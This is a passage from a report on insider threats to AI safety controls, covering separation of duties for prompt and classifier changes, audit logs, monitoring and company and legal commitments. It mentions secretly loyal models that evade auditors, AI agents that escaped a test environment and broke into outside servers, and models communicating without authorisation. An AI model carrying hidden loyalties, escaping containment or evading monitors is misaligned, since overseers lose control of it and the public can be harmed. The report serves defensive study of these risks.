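The evidence for these effects is suggestive but not strong. Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a generic security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that an effect follows from plausible assumptions, but not how large it is among real guards, let alone engineers. The designer Don Norman recommended Sagan's paper in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) and gave his informed opinion, not based on measurement, that many security measures by experts and amateurs weaken their systems.

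Sagan's argument is a good reason to distrust a third or fourth signature, but a weak reason to give up the second. An operator can reduce shirking by giving each approver a different job. One reads the assembled prompt, another checks whether the tests cover the topics it affects, and each signs only for their own job. The operator can also occasionally add a harmful edit that approvers should reject to the proposals, like the seeded items in a review queue, and block it from going live even if someone approves it.

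Requiring fewer approvals would give reviewers more time for each. An exemption for edits that can't change an answer, such as a corrected date format, is safer than one for edits that sound harmless, provided that the person who claims the exemption isn't the one who grants it. How dangerous an edit sounds is a poor guide, since the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts were about tone.

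### Teams too small to divide the work

A start-up can't fill the duty table with 15 different people, but three can be enough to stop any one of them from acting alone. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe run a small assistant, an automated release system deploys approved changes, and an outside firm keeps the audit log.

| Duty | System prompt | Judging criteria | Review decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
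| Approve | Ben | Chloe | Ana |
| Measure | Chloe | Ana | Ben |

Each person has one duty for each control, and nobody approves or measures a control they write. But each pair can still defeat one control. Ana and Ben can push through a harmful prompt, Ben and Chloe can loosen the judge's criteria, and Chloe and Ana can approve an accomplice's outputs. In each case the third person measures the result and may notice, so the company shouldn't let the other two decide what that person sees.

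The arrangement also fails when Ben is on holiday. Nash and Poland describe the same problem in offices where only one person with the right permission is present over lunch. If the rules stop the work, staff break them, for example by borrowing passwords, and the log then contains a false name. They suggest letting a colleague with the right permission repeat the first step and replace the original person as the one responsible for it. The original person can then do the second step.

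This works less well for prompts than for invoices, because a colleague who re-enters an invoice can check it against the paper original, while a prompt edit has no original. If the colleague resubmits Ana's edit in his own name without thinking about it and Ana approves it, she has in effect approved her own work. A small company is often better off letting the edit wait until Monday, unless it is an emergency.

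### Emergency changes that expire

An emergency change skips normal review, and somebody reviews it afterwards. Operators need this option because harm can spread while they look for a second approver. The Grok update of July 2025 was live for 16 hours, and no sensible rule would have delayed its removal. NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of delay before they require two people for actions that protect public safety. It also describes an audited override, which lets chosen roles bypass an access control under conditions the organisation defined beforehand, such as a threat to human life.

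An insider could use the same option, so the operator should limit what one person can do with it. One person on call can safely have the power to restore an earlier approved version or switch the product off, because neither introduces new wording. To make restoring possible, the operator must keep earlier versions ready for use, which NIST recommends for configurations generally. Changing the wording, raising a cut-off or approving a whole batch of flagged items carries more risk. Two people on call could confirm any of these in minutes, even at night.

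A rule that lets one person tighten a control but requires two to loosen it is hard to apply, because the two kinds of change are hard to tell apart. The instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation was worded as a restriction, but it hid information from users.

Each emergency change should expire unless someone other than its author renews it. With a limit of, say, 24 hours, a forgotten bad edit would last a day instead of months. But expiry can also undo a needed fix. If an emergency edit removed the lines that made a bot praise Hitler, its expiry would restore them. The author should therefore have to name a safe fallback when making the change, such as an older version or shutting the service down.

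Someone who wasn't on call should do the later review. The log should record the reason for the change, its exact content, when it expired and who renewed it. NIST includes unscheduled changes in ordinary change control, so they belong in the same record as the others. The number of emergencies also matters. Reviewers can study each one if there are only 3 among a quarter's 100 changes, but an insider's edit would not stand out among 40 (both figures are invented). If there are that many, most people have probably found the normal process too slow.

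### Leaders who can order the change

Two approvals are independent only if no one person controls both approvers' jobs. Otherwise, a chief executive could order one employee to write an edit and another to approve it, and the log would contain two names for a decision she made alone. If an approver refused, she might be able to dismiss them or give the role to someone more willing.

The first reason to bind leaders is how much damage they can do. Banerjee and Aarne point out that if a very capable AI model secretly served an executive, the executive could use it to influence policy and public debate for personal ends. They also consider junior engineers a risk, because these engineers have direct access to models and attract less attention than executives. But junior engineers normally have to get past a reviewer, and that check is weaker for a chief executive, who may employ the reviewer.

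*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The actor could be an executive at an AI company. According to the paper, researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and auditors who can only question those models fail to find them. The paper also cites a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. The description fits Grok 4, which looked up Musk's opinions in July 2025. That case shows that a deployed model can defer to one person, but not that any executive arranged it.

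The paper mainly concerns loyalties that come from training. A loyalty written into a system prompt or policy text would be easier to find, since anyone with access can read it. Dividing authority is therefore a more promising defence for prompts and policy texts than for model weights, provided that the people who read them are free to object.

An honest leader also benefits from limits on their own authority. After Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025, many people suspected that Musk had ordered the prompt change, and xAI had no public record that could confirm or rule this out. A log of every order to change the prompt, with a copy outside the executives' control, could have helped clear him if he had given no such order.

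The opposing argument is that a company's lawful leaders must be able to set its policy. Directors and executives answer to owners, courts and regulators for what the company does. An approver who could block any policy she disliked would have much of their power but little of their responsibility, and she might herself be the insider threat. Many of these policies are also ordinary editorial choices, such as how frankly an assistant talks about drugs. Banerjee and Aarne note that news networks already enforce editorial policies and social media platforms moderate content, and they consider the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty blurred even in organisations run entirely by people.

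Much of this conflict disappears if deciding a policy and carrying it out are separate duties. Under CM-5(4) of the NIST catalogue, the two people judge whether a change correctly implements an approved change, not whether the policy is wise. A chief executive who wanted the assistant to answer more questions about drug doses could then order this in the company's written policy, under her name. The approver would have to accept an edit that carried out her decision and reject one that also told the assistant to praise her.

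*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as directives in a published specification of the model's behaviour, but that secret loyalties are designed to escape all three. A leader who has to state a policy openly keeps her authority over it and loses only the ability to change the assistant secretly. Some details, such as the exact threshold of a filter against weapons advice, may have to stay confidential, but the company can still show them to an auditor.

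Dividing authority works only if approvers can refuse safely. The leader shouldn't be able to dismiss an approver or take away the role without the agreement of the board or another body outside the leader's control. Changes to the list of approvers should also need approval from two people, and the board should hear of any removal that follows a refusal. No executive's account should be able to bypass the release system.

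A founder who controls the board can still defeat these safeguards, and so can a board that openly adopts a harmful policy. Separation of duties can't correct a bad decision that the company makes through its proper procedure, so the correction has to come from someone outside the company.

### Whether an AI reviewer counts as a second person

AI now writes much of the software at technology companies. Banerjee and Aarne cite large companies' statements that it generates 25–30% of their new code, though these figures are probably out of date. They also report that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, said AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025. People can't carefully read every change if AI agents propose so many, so companies have a strong reason to let another AI agent, which doesn't become less thorough as it reads more edits, approve them.

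An AI reviewer can hold one of the two keys under the original theory, since Saltzer and Schroeder allowed distinct programs to hold them. They required that no single breach of trust be enough to defeat the control. Whether an AI reviewer meets that requirement depends on whether any one person can change the behaviour of both the agent that writes an edit and the agent that reviews it.

When one AI agent's proposals need a second agent's approval, one person can often control both agents. If both read the same instruction file from the company's code repository, an engineer who edits that file can change what the first agent proposes and what the second accepts. The log will contain two approvals from two accounts, but the engineer controls both. Even without a shared file, two copies of one model aren't fully independent, because whoever changes the model changes both copies, and the copies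 are likely to overlook the same problems.

NIST strictly defines independence for filters that inspect data passing between secure networks. Independent filters run as separate processes and use different code and supporting libraries. For example, two image filters might be built on different vendors' software. Independent AI reviewers would similarly use models from different suppliers, with instructions that different teams write and control. Even this may not be enough, because in tests on judges by Yang and colleagues, models from different companies shared many errors when they used the same prompt.

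An AI reviewer is in effect an automated judge of changes, and its instructions are its judging criteria. The duty table should list those instructions with their own writer, approver and test owner. The test owner can keep a fixed set of good and bad edits with human labels and regularly have the reviewer rescore them, as with an anchor set. At a minimum, people must approve changes to the reviewer itself, because otherwise it could approve a weaker version of its own instructions.

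The operator also has to decide who counts as the author of an edit that an AI agent produced. If the log lists only the agent, the engineer who gave it the task could approve the edit as if someone else had written it. NIST's access rules cover both users and programs that act on their behalf, and NIST warns that software running with more privileges than its user can indirectly give the user those privileges. The log should therefore record the engineer as the author, and her agent should not be allowed to approve anything that she couldn't approve herself.

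Accountability is another reason not to count an AI reviewer as the second person. NIST holds both people in a dual authorisation accountable for the change. If an employee approves a harmful edit, the company can discipline them and an investigator can ask who pressured them, whereas the company can only replace or retrain a model.

The most useful arrangement lets the AI reviewer reject an edit but not provide either of the two required approvals. A compromised AI reviewer could then delay good changes, including urgent repairs, but a bad change would still need approval from two people. Those people may stop reading the edits because the AI has already checked them, which is another case of social shirking. An operator can limit this by having each human approver record a decision before seeing the AI's verdict, and by looking closely at edits where the human and the AI disagree.

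## Finding the person: access logs, behavioural monitoring and staff reports

A harmful change can still take effect if two people collude or one person finds a gap in the division of duties. Investigators then have to work out who made the change, using the operator's logs, software that looks for unusual behaviour, and colleagues' reports.

### What an audit log has to record

An audit log should let an investigator reconstruct a change without relying on the people who made it. An entry like "prompt updated by user 4417" isn't enough, because it leaves out the wording, who approved the change and which conversations it affected.

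| Event | What changed | Who took part | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Full assembled text before and after, including switches and overrides | Author, approver, and the engineer behind any AI agent | When each server loaded and dropped the text |
| Criteria change | Old and new policy text, scoring guide, cut-off, judge version, test cases and anchor baseline | Author, approver, and whoever compared the verdicts | First and last output scored under each version |
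| Approval | The item, the decision and reason, the judge's score, and the guide in force | Submitter, reviewer, and whoever or whatever assigned the item | When the reviewer opened the item, decided it and released the output or account |

The log also has to record changes to access rights. If an engineer joins the group of approvers for one afternoon, her approval looks valid unless the investigator can see when she joined and who added her.

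An account name in a log doesn't prove who was using the account. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in a guide based on Carnegie Mellon University's collection of over 3,000 insider cases, describe a help desk technician at a telecommunications firm who stole colleagues' passwords and gave them to an outsider, who defaced the company's website. In such a case, login records identify the wrong people. The guide suggests comparing logins with door-badge records, since an account in use at an office desk while its owner is out of the building has probably been stolen.

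A log of changes also can't reveal a control that never ran. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons were missing from contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Nobody had tampered with them. To find such a gap, an operator needs a regular record of which controls are active on each route to the model.

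### Why administrators can't keep their own log

Gardner and colleagues point out that system administrators can usually log in as other users, alter log files and falsify monitoring reports. An administrator who can also deploy prompts can make an unapproved change and delete the log entry that names them. The guide therefore requires that administrators have no control over audits of their own work. A company with only one administrator can send its logs to a non-technical manager or an independent auditor.

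Software can make later alterations visible by linking the entries. Each entry *e*ᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 501. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 500 onwards, but couldn't change the copy of the latest hash that an outside firm received an hour ago, so the two hashes would differ. The difference proves that someone altered the log, but the outside firm also needs a copy of the entries to restore the original.

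Access to investigation records needs limits too. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws lessons for nuclear facilities from cases in many fields. One case is Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia and could search the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. An AI company can let engineers read the history of prompt changes, but it should keep searches about particular employees in a separate system. Another team should keep a log of the investigators' own searches.

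### What linked records reveal

In an invented case, an account edits the scoring guide at 16:10 on a Monday so that advice on changing a prescribed dose gets a lower score. A second person approves the edit. At 9:25 the next morning, during a shift in the review queue, the same account approves a flagged reply that explains how to alter a prescription. A week earlier, it had proposed deleting the line about prescription drugs from the system prompt, but an approver refused.

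Each log looks normal by itself. The prompt log contains a rejected proposal, which is common. The criteria log contains an edit with a plausible reason and a valid approval. The review log contains a decision that fits the guide in force, and a blind second reviewer using the same guide might well agree with it. When linked, the records show one person trying to loosen the same rule in two places, then applying the looser rule herself.

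There may still be an innocent explanation, because a policy specialist who edits guides and also reviews items will often do both on the same topic. Suppose she approves 50 items a day, spread evenly over 50 topics. The chance that at least one of the next day's approvals concerns the topic she has just edited is

1 − (49/50)⁵⁰ = 64%

A match in time and topic is therefore almost worthless as evidence. It is much more informative to look for approvals that the old guide would have blocked. If the new wording decides 5% of approvals on that topic, the chance of an innocent match falls to about 5% per edit. With ten such edits a month across the company, chance would produce one match every two months, few enough for an independent person to reread each item under the old guide. (All these figures are invented.)

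The logs can be linked only if they use the same identifier for each person, synchronised clocks and the same version numbers for the judging criteria. Reviewers at an outside firm may appear under other names in the firm's system, so the operator's contract should require a list matching those names to the identifiers in the operator's logs.

Past cases show that organisations can miss insider threats when they keep records apart. Gardner and colleagues describe an insider who switched off her organisation's antivirus software, installed malware, got into her supervisor's computer and planted destructive code on a critical server. The organisation treated these as separate events and responded to none of them. Bunn and Sagan recount how the US Army and an FBI-led task force handled warnings about Major Nidal Hasan, who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. The Army kept detailed files on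 officers only at their local post and destroyed them when the officer moved. Two offices of the task force failed to monitor his emails with a foreign terrorist because each believed the other was doing so.

These cases look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. The guide claims that software for linking logs would have raised a high-priority alert about the antivirus case. It probably would have, but it would also have flagged people who had done nothing wrong, and the guide doesn't estimate how many.

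### Why most flagged people are innocent

Behavioural monitoring raises an alert when someone does something unusual for them or their role. It might flag a reviewer who opens the judging criteria at three in the morning. The CERT guide by Gardner and colleagues lists about 40 possible data sources, including login and configuration records, emails, chats, travel, company credit cards and performance reviews.

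The difficulty is that malicious insiders are rare. In an invented example, 3,000 people have access and 3 of them are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Innocent | 30 | 2,967 | 2,997 |

The detector produces about 33 names, and fewer than 3 of them are guilty. The probability that a flagged person is malicious is

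(0.9 × 3) / (0.9 × 3 + 0.01 × 2,997) = 8.3%

or about one in 12. This is the base-rate problem: even a small error rate among a large innocent group produces more names than a high detection rate among a tiny guilty one. The alert is still useful, since it raises the probability from 0.1% to 8.3%, but someone who treated it as proof would be wrong 11 times out of 12.

Catching all 3 malicious people instead of 90% of them would raise the probability that a flagged person is malicious to only 9.1%. Cutting wrongful flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, so a buyer of such software should ask about its false alarms first. Wrongful flags also accumulate when the detector runs repeatedly. If it flags a new random 1% of innocent people every month, about 340 of them will have come under suspicion within a year.

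Warning signs that colleagues notice have the same weakness. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of IT sabotage in critical infrastructure, in which 97% of the insiders had worried supervisors or coworkers before the attack. Such worries are worth taking seriously, but the study started from people who had committed sabotage, so it doesn't show how many employees who worry their colleagues never harm anyone. If 10% of innocent staff also worried their colleagues (an invented rate), a company of 3,000 with 3 saboteurs would have about 300 such innocent employees.

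### How to investigate an alert

An investigation should start with the controls, not the flagged person's private life. Independent reviewers can recheck that person's recent prompt edits, criteria changes and approvals without knowing whose they are. If they find a harmful change, the operator can reverse it immediately to protect users, without accusing anyone.

The recheck also narrows the list. Suppose it finds a harmful change for 90% of the malicious people and, because of honest mistakes, for 5% of the innocent ones (again invented rates). About four names remain, of which 2.4, or roughly 62%, are guilty on average. That justifies a closer investigation, perhaps including interviews or work messages, but not dismissal, because more than a third of the people left are innocent.

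The calculation assumes the recheck is independent of the alert. If both respond to the same thing, such as night work by an on-call engineer, the second result adds little evidence. Reviewers who know someone is under suspicion may also read an ordinary mistake as a deliberate one.

A monitoring system has to produce no more alerts than staff can investigate. In 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four layers of fences at the Y-12 nuclear facility in Tennessee and reached a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. Bunn and Sagan write that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. The guards had apparently grown tired of checking them, and the cameras that could have shown the cause of an alarm had been broken for months. An operator whose team can properly investigate ten alerts a month should set its detector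 to produce about that many and accept that it will miss some people.

### Anthropic's plan for central records

Anthropic has a goal that combines many of these ideas. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a list of non-binding safety goals, includes "moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state" by 1 January 2027. The company wants to keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to analyse them for security threats and concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders.

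The goal was still open in the 19 October 2026 version, with the same wording and date as in May. None of the 12 updates Anthropic had published by then reports progress on it, although several report on other goals. On 1 December, Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. That may help, but it isn't evidence that the records will be ready on time.

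Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists automatic monitoring of Claude Code use and of pull requests (proposals to merge a code change). According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, however, the company acknowledged in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October that its monitoring of AI models doesn't extend to every internal and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports monitoring in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. The filing and OpenAI's statement both concern the behaviour of models, so they reveal little about how either company monitors its staff.

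Anthropic's roadmap gives theft, sabotage and manipulated training as reasons for the goal. It is unclear whether its "critical AI development activities" include edits to live prompts, judging criteria or review decisions. If the records cover only training, they would miss all three of these ways for an insider to weaken a control without touching the model.

AI could check far more of the records than people can, but the base-rate problem would remain. Its criteria would also need an approver and an anchor set, as an AI reviewer's do, because whoever writes them could make the AI overlook a team or a type of change. Caution is also needed because, according to Anthropic's filing, AI systems assigned to assess other models have themselves misbehaved.

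Organisations have a practical reason to cover people and AI agents in the same records. If an engineer tells an agent to edit a prompt, the instruction and the edit might each look ordinary in separate records. Martin and Mercer argue that some concepts from personnel security also apply to AI insiders, but they admit that personnel security itself relies on customs and practices supported by only limited evidence.

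### Staff reports as a way of detecting insiders

Colleagues can notice things that no log contains, such as an odd request to approve an edit quickly or a reviewer who asks to swap items. They are also the best source of evidence when a superior orders both an edit and its approval, because the log then looks normal.

But staff often don't report warning signs about their colleagues. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear plants before his arrest in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He called coworkers "infidels" and spoke of a coming holy war, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported it, although the rules required them to. Hasan's superiors preferred to let him transfer because removing an officer took so much effort. Requiring staff to report concerns therefore isn't enough. In 2025 Anthropic announced insider-risk training and an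 incentive programme for internal "risk reporting", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*.

A report can also reach the right people and have no effect. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, September 2026) describes emails to top executives from two OpenAI employees who worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Months later, the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. According to the newspaper, the executives had ignored the warnings. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues, according to a summary published with the article in the Straits Times.

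The emails concerned the security of tests, and nobody has suggested that an insider tampered with a control. The case is relevant because a warning about a colleague's prompt edit would have to go through the same kind of channel. A second warning sign at OpenAI seems to have stopped at a lower level of the company. According to OpenAI's own report, which the US congressman Greg Casar cites in a letter to Anthropic, an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but the significance of this "was not escalated". The attack followed in July.

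An operator can guard against both failures by giving every report a named owner and a deadline for a written answer. If the deadline passes without one, the report should go automatically to someone outside the management line, such as a board committee. No report should go only to the manager of the person it concerns.

Staff reports can be false, through misunderstanding or malice, and a colluding insider might even accuse an honest approver to get rid of her. Reports therefore need the same treatment as alerts, starting with a recheck of the changes. But a report and an alert that arise independently are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Suppose colleagues report 30% of malicious people and 0.5% of innocent ones (invented rates). About 84% of the people flagged by both colleagues and the detector would then be malicious. On average, however, fewer than one of the three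 malicious people would be flagged by both, so an operator that waited for both would usually miss at least two of them.

### Monitoring, trust and whistleblowers

Staff who feel watched may stop talking to one another, to outside evaluators or to the reporting channel, and the company then loses information that logs can't supply. Gardner and colleagues recommend starting with an organisation's most critical assets, telling staff they are being monitored, and consulting lawyers first. They also warn that administrators need to feel trusted. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures and ombudsmen, provided staff can see that complaints lead to action. They reason that disgruntled employees are more likely to become insider threats and less likely to report anything.

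A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell protecting information from punishing criticism. In early October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack, even though talking to METR was his job. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he received no details and nothing in writing. Balesni denied an implied accusation that he had leaked intellectual property.

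OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that it keeps individual employment matters private. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no more specific reason.

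The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A company may have good reasons not to publish a personnel file, and a real insider could falsely claim to be a whistleblower. But the researchers' former colleagues can't tell which contacts with outsiders are safe, and the three say the dismissals have already made people afraid to speak. Without publishing anything, a company in this position could give the dismissed employee the specific allegations in writing and let a body outside the management line examine the evidence.

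An executive could also use the monitoring tools' central record of everything staff do to find out who had complained about him. Searches for a named employee should therefore need approval from two people, at least one of them outside that executive's control. The behavioural detector should not monitor the reporting channel or agreed contacts with outside evaluators. Laws protect some whistleblowers, but a company can adopt these safeguards whether or not a law requires them.

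An operator can avoid much of the conflict between security and privacy by monitoring the controls more closely than the people. It can record every prompt edit, criteria change and approval in full without reading anyone's private messages. This may also produce better alerts. If only 150 of the 3,000 people in the earlier example can change the three controls, and all 3 malicious people are among them, the same detector would flag about four people on average, of whom 2.7 would be guilty. If malicious people were no more common among the 150 than elsewhere, the share of flagged people who are guilty would stay at 8.3%, but far fewer innocent people would be flagged.

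Records of changes can't show that someone was bribed or threatened. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* argues for human and social approaches alongside technology, and a reviewer threatened by criminals is a good example of why. She needs someone she can safely tell, and software that flags her wrong approvals would find her only after the harm had begun.

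## What companies have committed to and what the law requires

People outside a company can't see who approves its prompt edits or resets its judge's cut-off, so they can hold the company only to what it has promised in writing and what the law requires. Most of these commitments and laws focus on insiders who might steal model weights, and few deal directly with system prompts, judging criteria or review decisions.

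### The insiders that Anthropic's security standard leaves out

Anthropic protects its most capable models under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic states that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3", because defending against them would take more investment in security than the company had yet made.

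The report defines "sophisticated" insiders by access rather than skill, as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. A a brilliant prompt writer without such access is therefore unsophisticated. ASL-3 security covers unsophisticated insiders only as possible thieves of the weights, so it wouldn't stop the prompt writer from deleting a safety instruction.

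The exclusion dates from May 2025, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Until then, Anthropic had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. It justified the change by arguing that the weapons threat depends on many people using an unguarded model. In its view, a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) is more likely to lead to such widespread use than theft, and few employees could steal a model.

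This reasoning is plausible for theft but doesn't apply to the safeguards. An employee who switches off a classifier can give many people an unguarded model without stealing anything. Anthropic did something similar by accident when its biological weapons classifiers were missing from contractors' chats for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

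The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is. Anthropic later had a newer model search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate tests of the safeguards, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. That outcome is reassuring, but it doesn't reduce what someone could do with the setting.

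According to ai.rud.is, the August report still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, and Anthropic says that no leading AI developer can currently defend against them. The report also describes contractors at data-labelling firms who exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody had reached the weights, but protecting them had not kept contractors from misusing the models.

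### What Anthropic promises about changes to safeguards

The February report lists a form of two-person approval in which a second employee has to approve requests for access to model weights "and other sensitive resources". Those resources might include the prompt store or the judge's cut-offs, but the wording is too general to tell. The rule also requires approval only for access, not for each change, so an engineer whose access to a configuration service has been approved may be able to make many edits there alone.

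Anthropic also has people review code before it enters shared codebases, and a Claude model compares the stated purpose of each proposed change with its actual effect. This could catch an edit that is described as tidying up but deletes a safety instruction, if the instruction is stored in one of those codebases.

The same report gives evidence that people approve actions out of habit. When Claude Code asks employees to approve a command, their review appears weak against even simple attempts to make the command look relevant. Anthropic thinks this is because almost none of the commands turn out to be malicious. Most users also approve code changes automatically. People may read a colleague's edit more carefully than an AI's, but the reason for any inattention would be the same.

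In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to keeping its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. An insider who loosened the judging criteria enough to weaken the classifiers below that level would put the company in breach of its own policy. But the commitment doesn't specify who may change the criteria, and it doesn't cover subjects such as self-harm or forged prescriptions.

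Anthropic promises to keep its practice in line with the safeguards its Risk Reports describe, or to report noteworthy deviations. It generally reports these in the next Risk Report. The reports appear every three to six months, so the public might not learn of a loosened classifier for six months.

The policy's most demanding passage on insiders recommends controls for the whole industry. By the time AI can automate research, these controls should prevent even malicious employees with the highest level of access from gaining significant help in causing a catastrophe. They would apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to following this recommendation. Its own plan for that stage includes the central records of AI development.

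The policy does make a firm commitment that employees can report breaches anonymously and choose between recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer in charge of the policy. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient has to be a board member. An employee who discovered a weakened bioweapons classifier could use this channel, but the policy covers only catastrophic risks, so a politically slanted prompt might not breach it.

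### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's wording is broader. The company wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which Delaney and colleagues quote, that safeguards need to be robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external". In principle this covers any safeguard, including a system prompt or a review queue. But it sets a goal without specifying a procedure that an outsider could check, such as a second signature.

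Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 describes measures for internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control, but that passage does not address misconduct by employees. xAI's framework of June 2026 has no rule about who may change a prompt.

| Text | Relevant wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Report (February 2026) | A second employee approves access to sensitive resources | Weights by name; prompts and judging criteria only if Anthropic counts them as sensitive |
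| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) | Classifiers stay at least as robust as the first version | Strength of the judge for chemical and biological weapons |
| Anthropic, recommendation to the industry (July 2026) | Controls bind everyone, including the CEO | Misuse of internal tools and unauthorised changes to models |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safeguards withstand malicious insiders | All safeguards in principle, none by name |
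| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Measures against models that undermine human control | Behaviour of models, not of staff |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework (June 2026) | Insiders are a threat and system prompts are a safeguard | Both, but without a rule connecting them |

None of these passages mentions the reviewers who rule on flagged outputs, so an operator could meet every commitment in the table and still let reviewers choose their own cases.

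### California and New York enforce what companies write down

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe the texts of the two laws as substantially identical. Both laws bind developers of the most powerful models, and SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish and comply with a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from their internal use of models.

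SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal as well as external parties. Like most of the company documents, this requirement focuses on protecting the weights.

Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. Under SB 53, companies that break their published commitments face monetary penalties, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. A company that promises two-person approval for every prompt edit could therefore be penalised when an engineer skips it. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to use "appropriate controls". The penalties make precise promises more valuable to the public, but they also give lawyers a reason to advise companies against making them.

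A rule about second approvals may carry less legal weight if it appears only in a voluntary document than if it appears in a legal compliance framework. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and addresses its legal duties in separate documents. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which Anthropic says covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that the framework also covers loss of control over an AI system.

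The focus on catastrophic risk leaves out much of what insiders have done. The edit that made Grok bring up "white genocide" in May 2025 misled and offended many people, but it was far from catastrophic. Loosening a bioweapons classifier would be much closer to the risks the law addresses. According to Delaney and colleagues, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but only 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt.

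SB 53's whistleblower protection is similarly limited. It covers only reports of violations of the law and of specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. An employee who reported the loosened classifier would probably have a stronger claim to protection than one who reported the Grok edit.

### The European code names insiders

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models binds only the companies that sign it. Others have to show another way that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to Delaney and colleagues, the code's Appendix 4.4 requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". A deleted safety instruction could count as sabotage, but the code's examples are acts by models, so a company could read the duty as excluding it.

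Two reporting duties in the code could help an overseer. Signatories must describe to the European AI Office all the security measures they have implemented and how they use a model, including to oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office should therefore learn if a company uses one of its large models as an automated judge. But knowing that a judge exists is much less useful than having its criteria and their history, because an insider can change the criteria without changing how the company uses the model.

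Signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. These deadlines, like the American ones, help only if the company has noticed the incident. Anthropic took eleven months to discover that its classifiers weren't running on contractors' chats.

### Means, motive and opportunity

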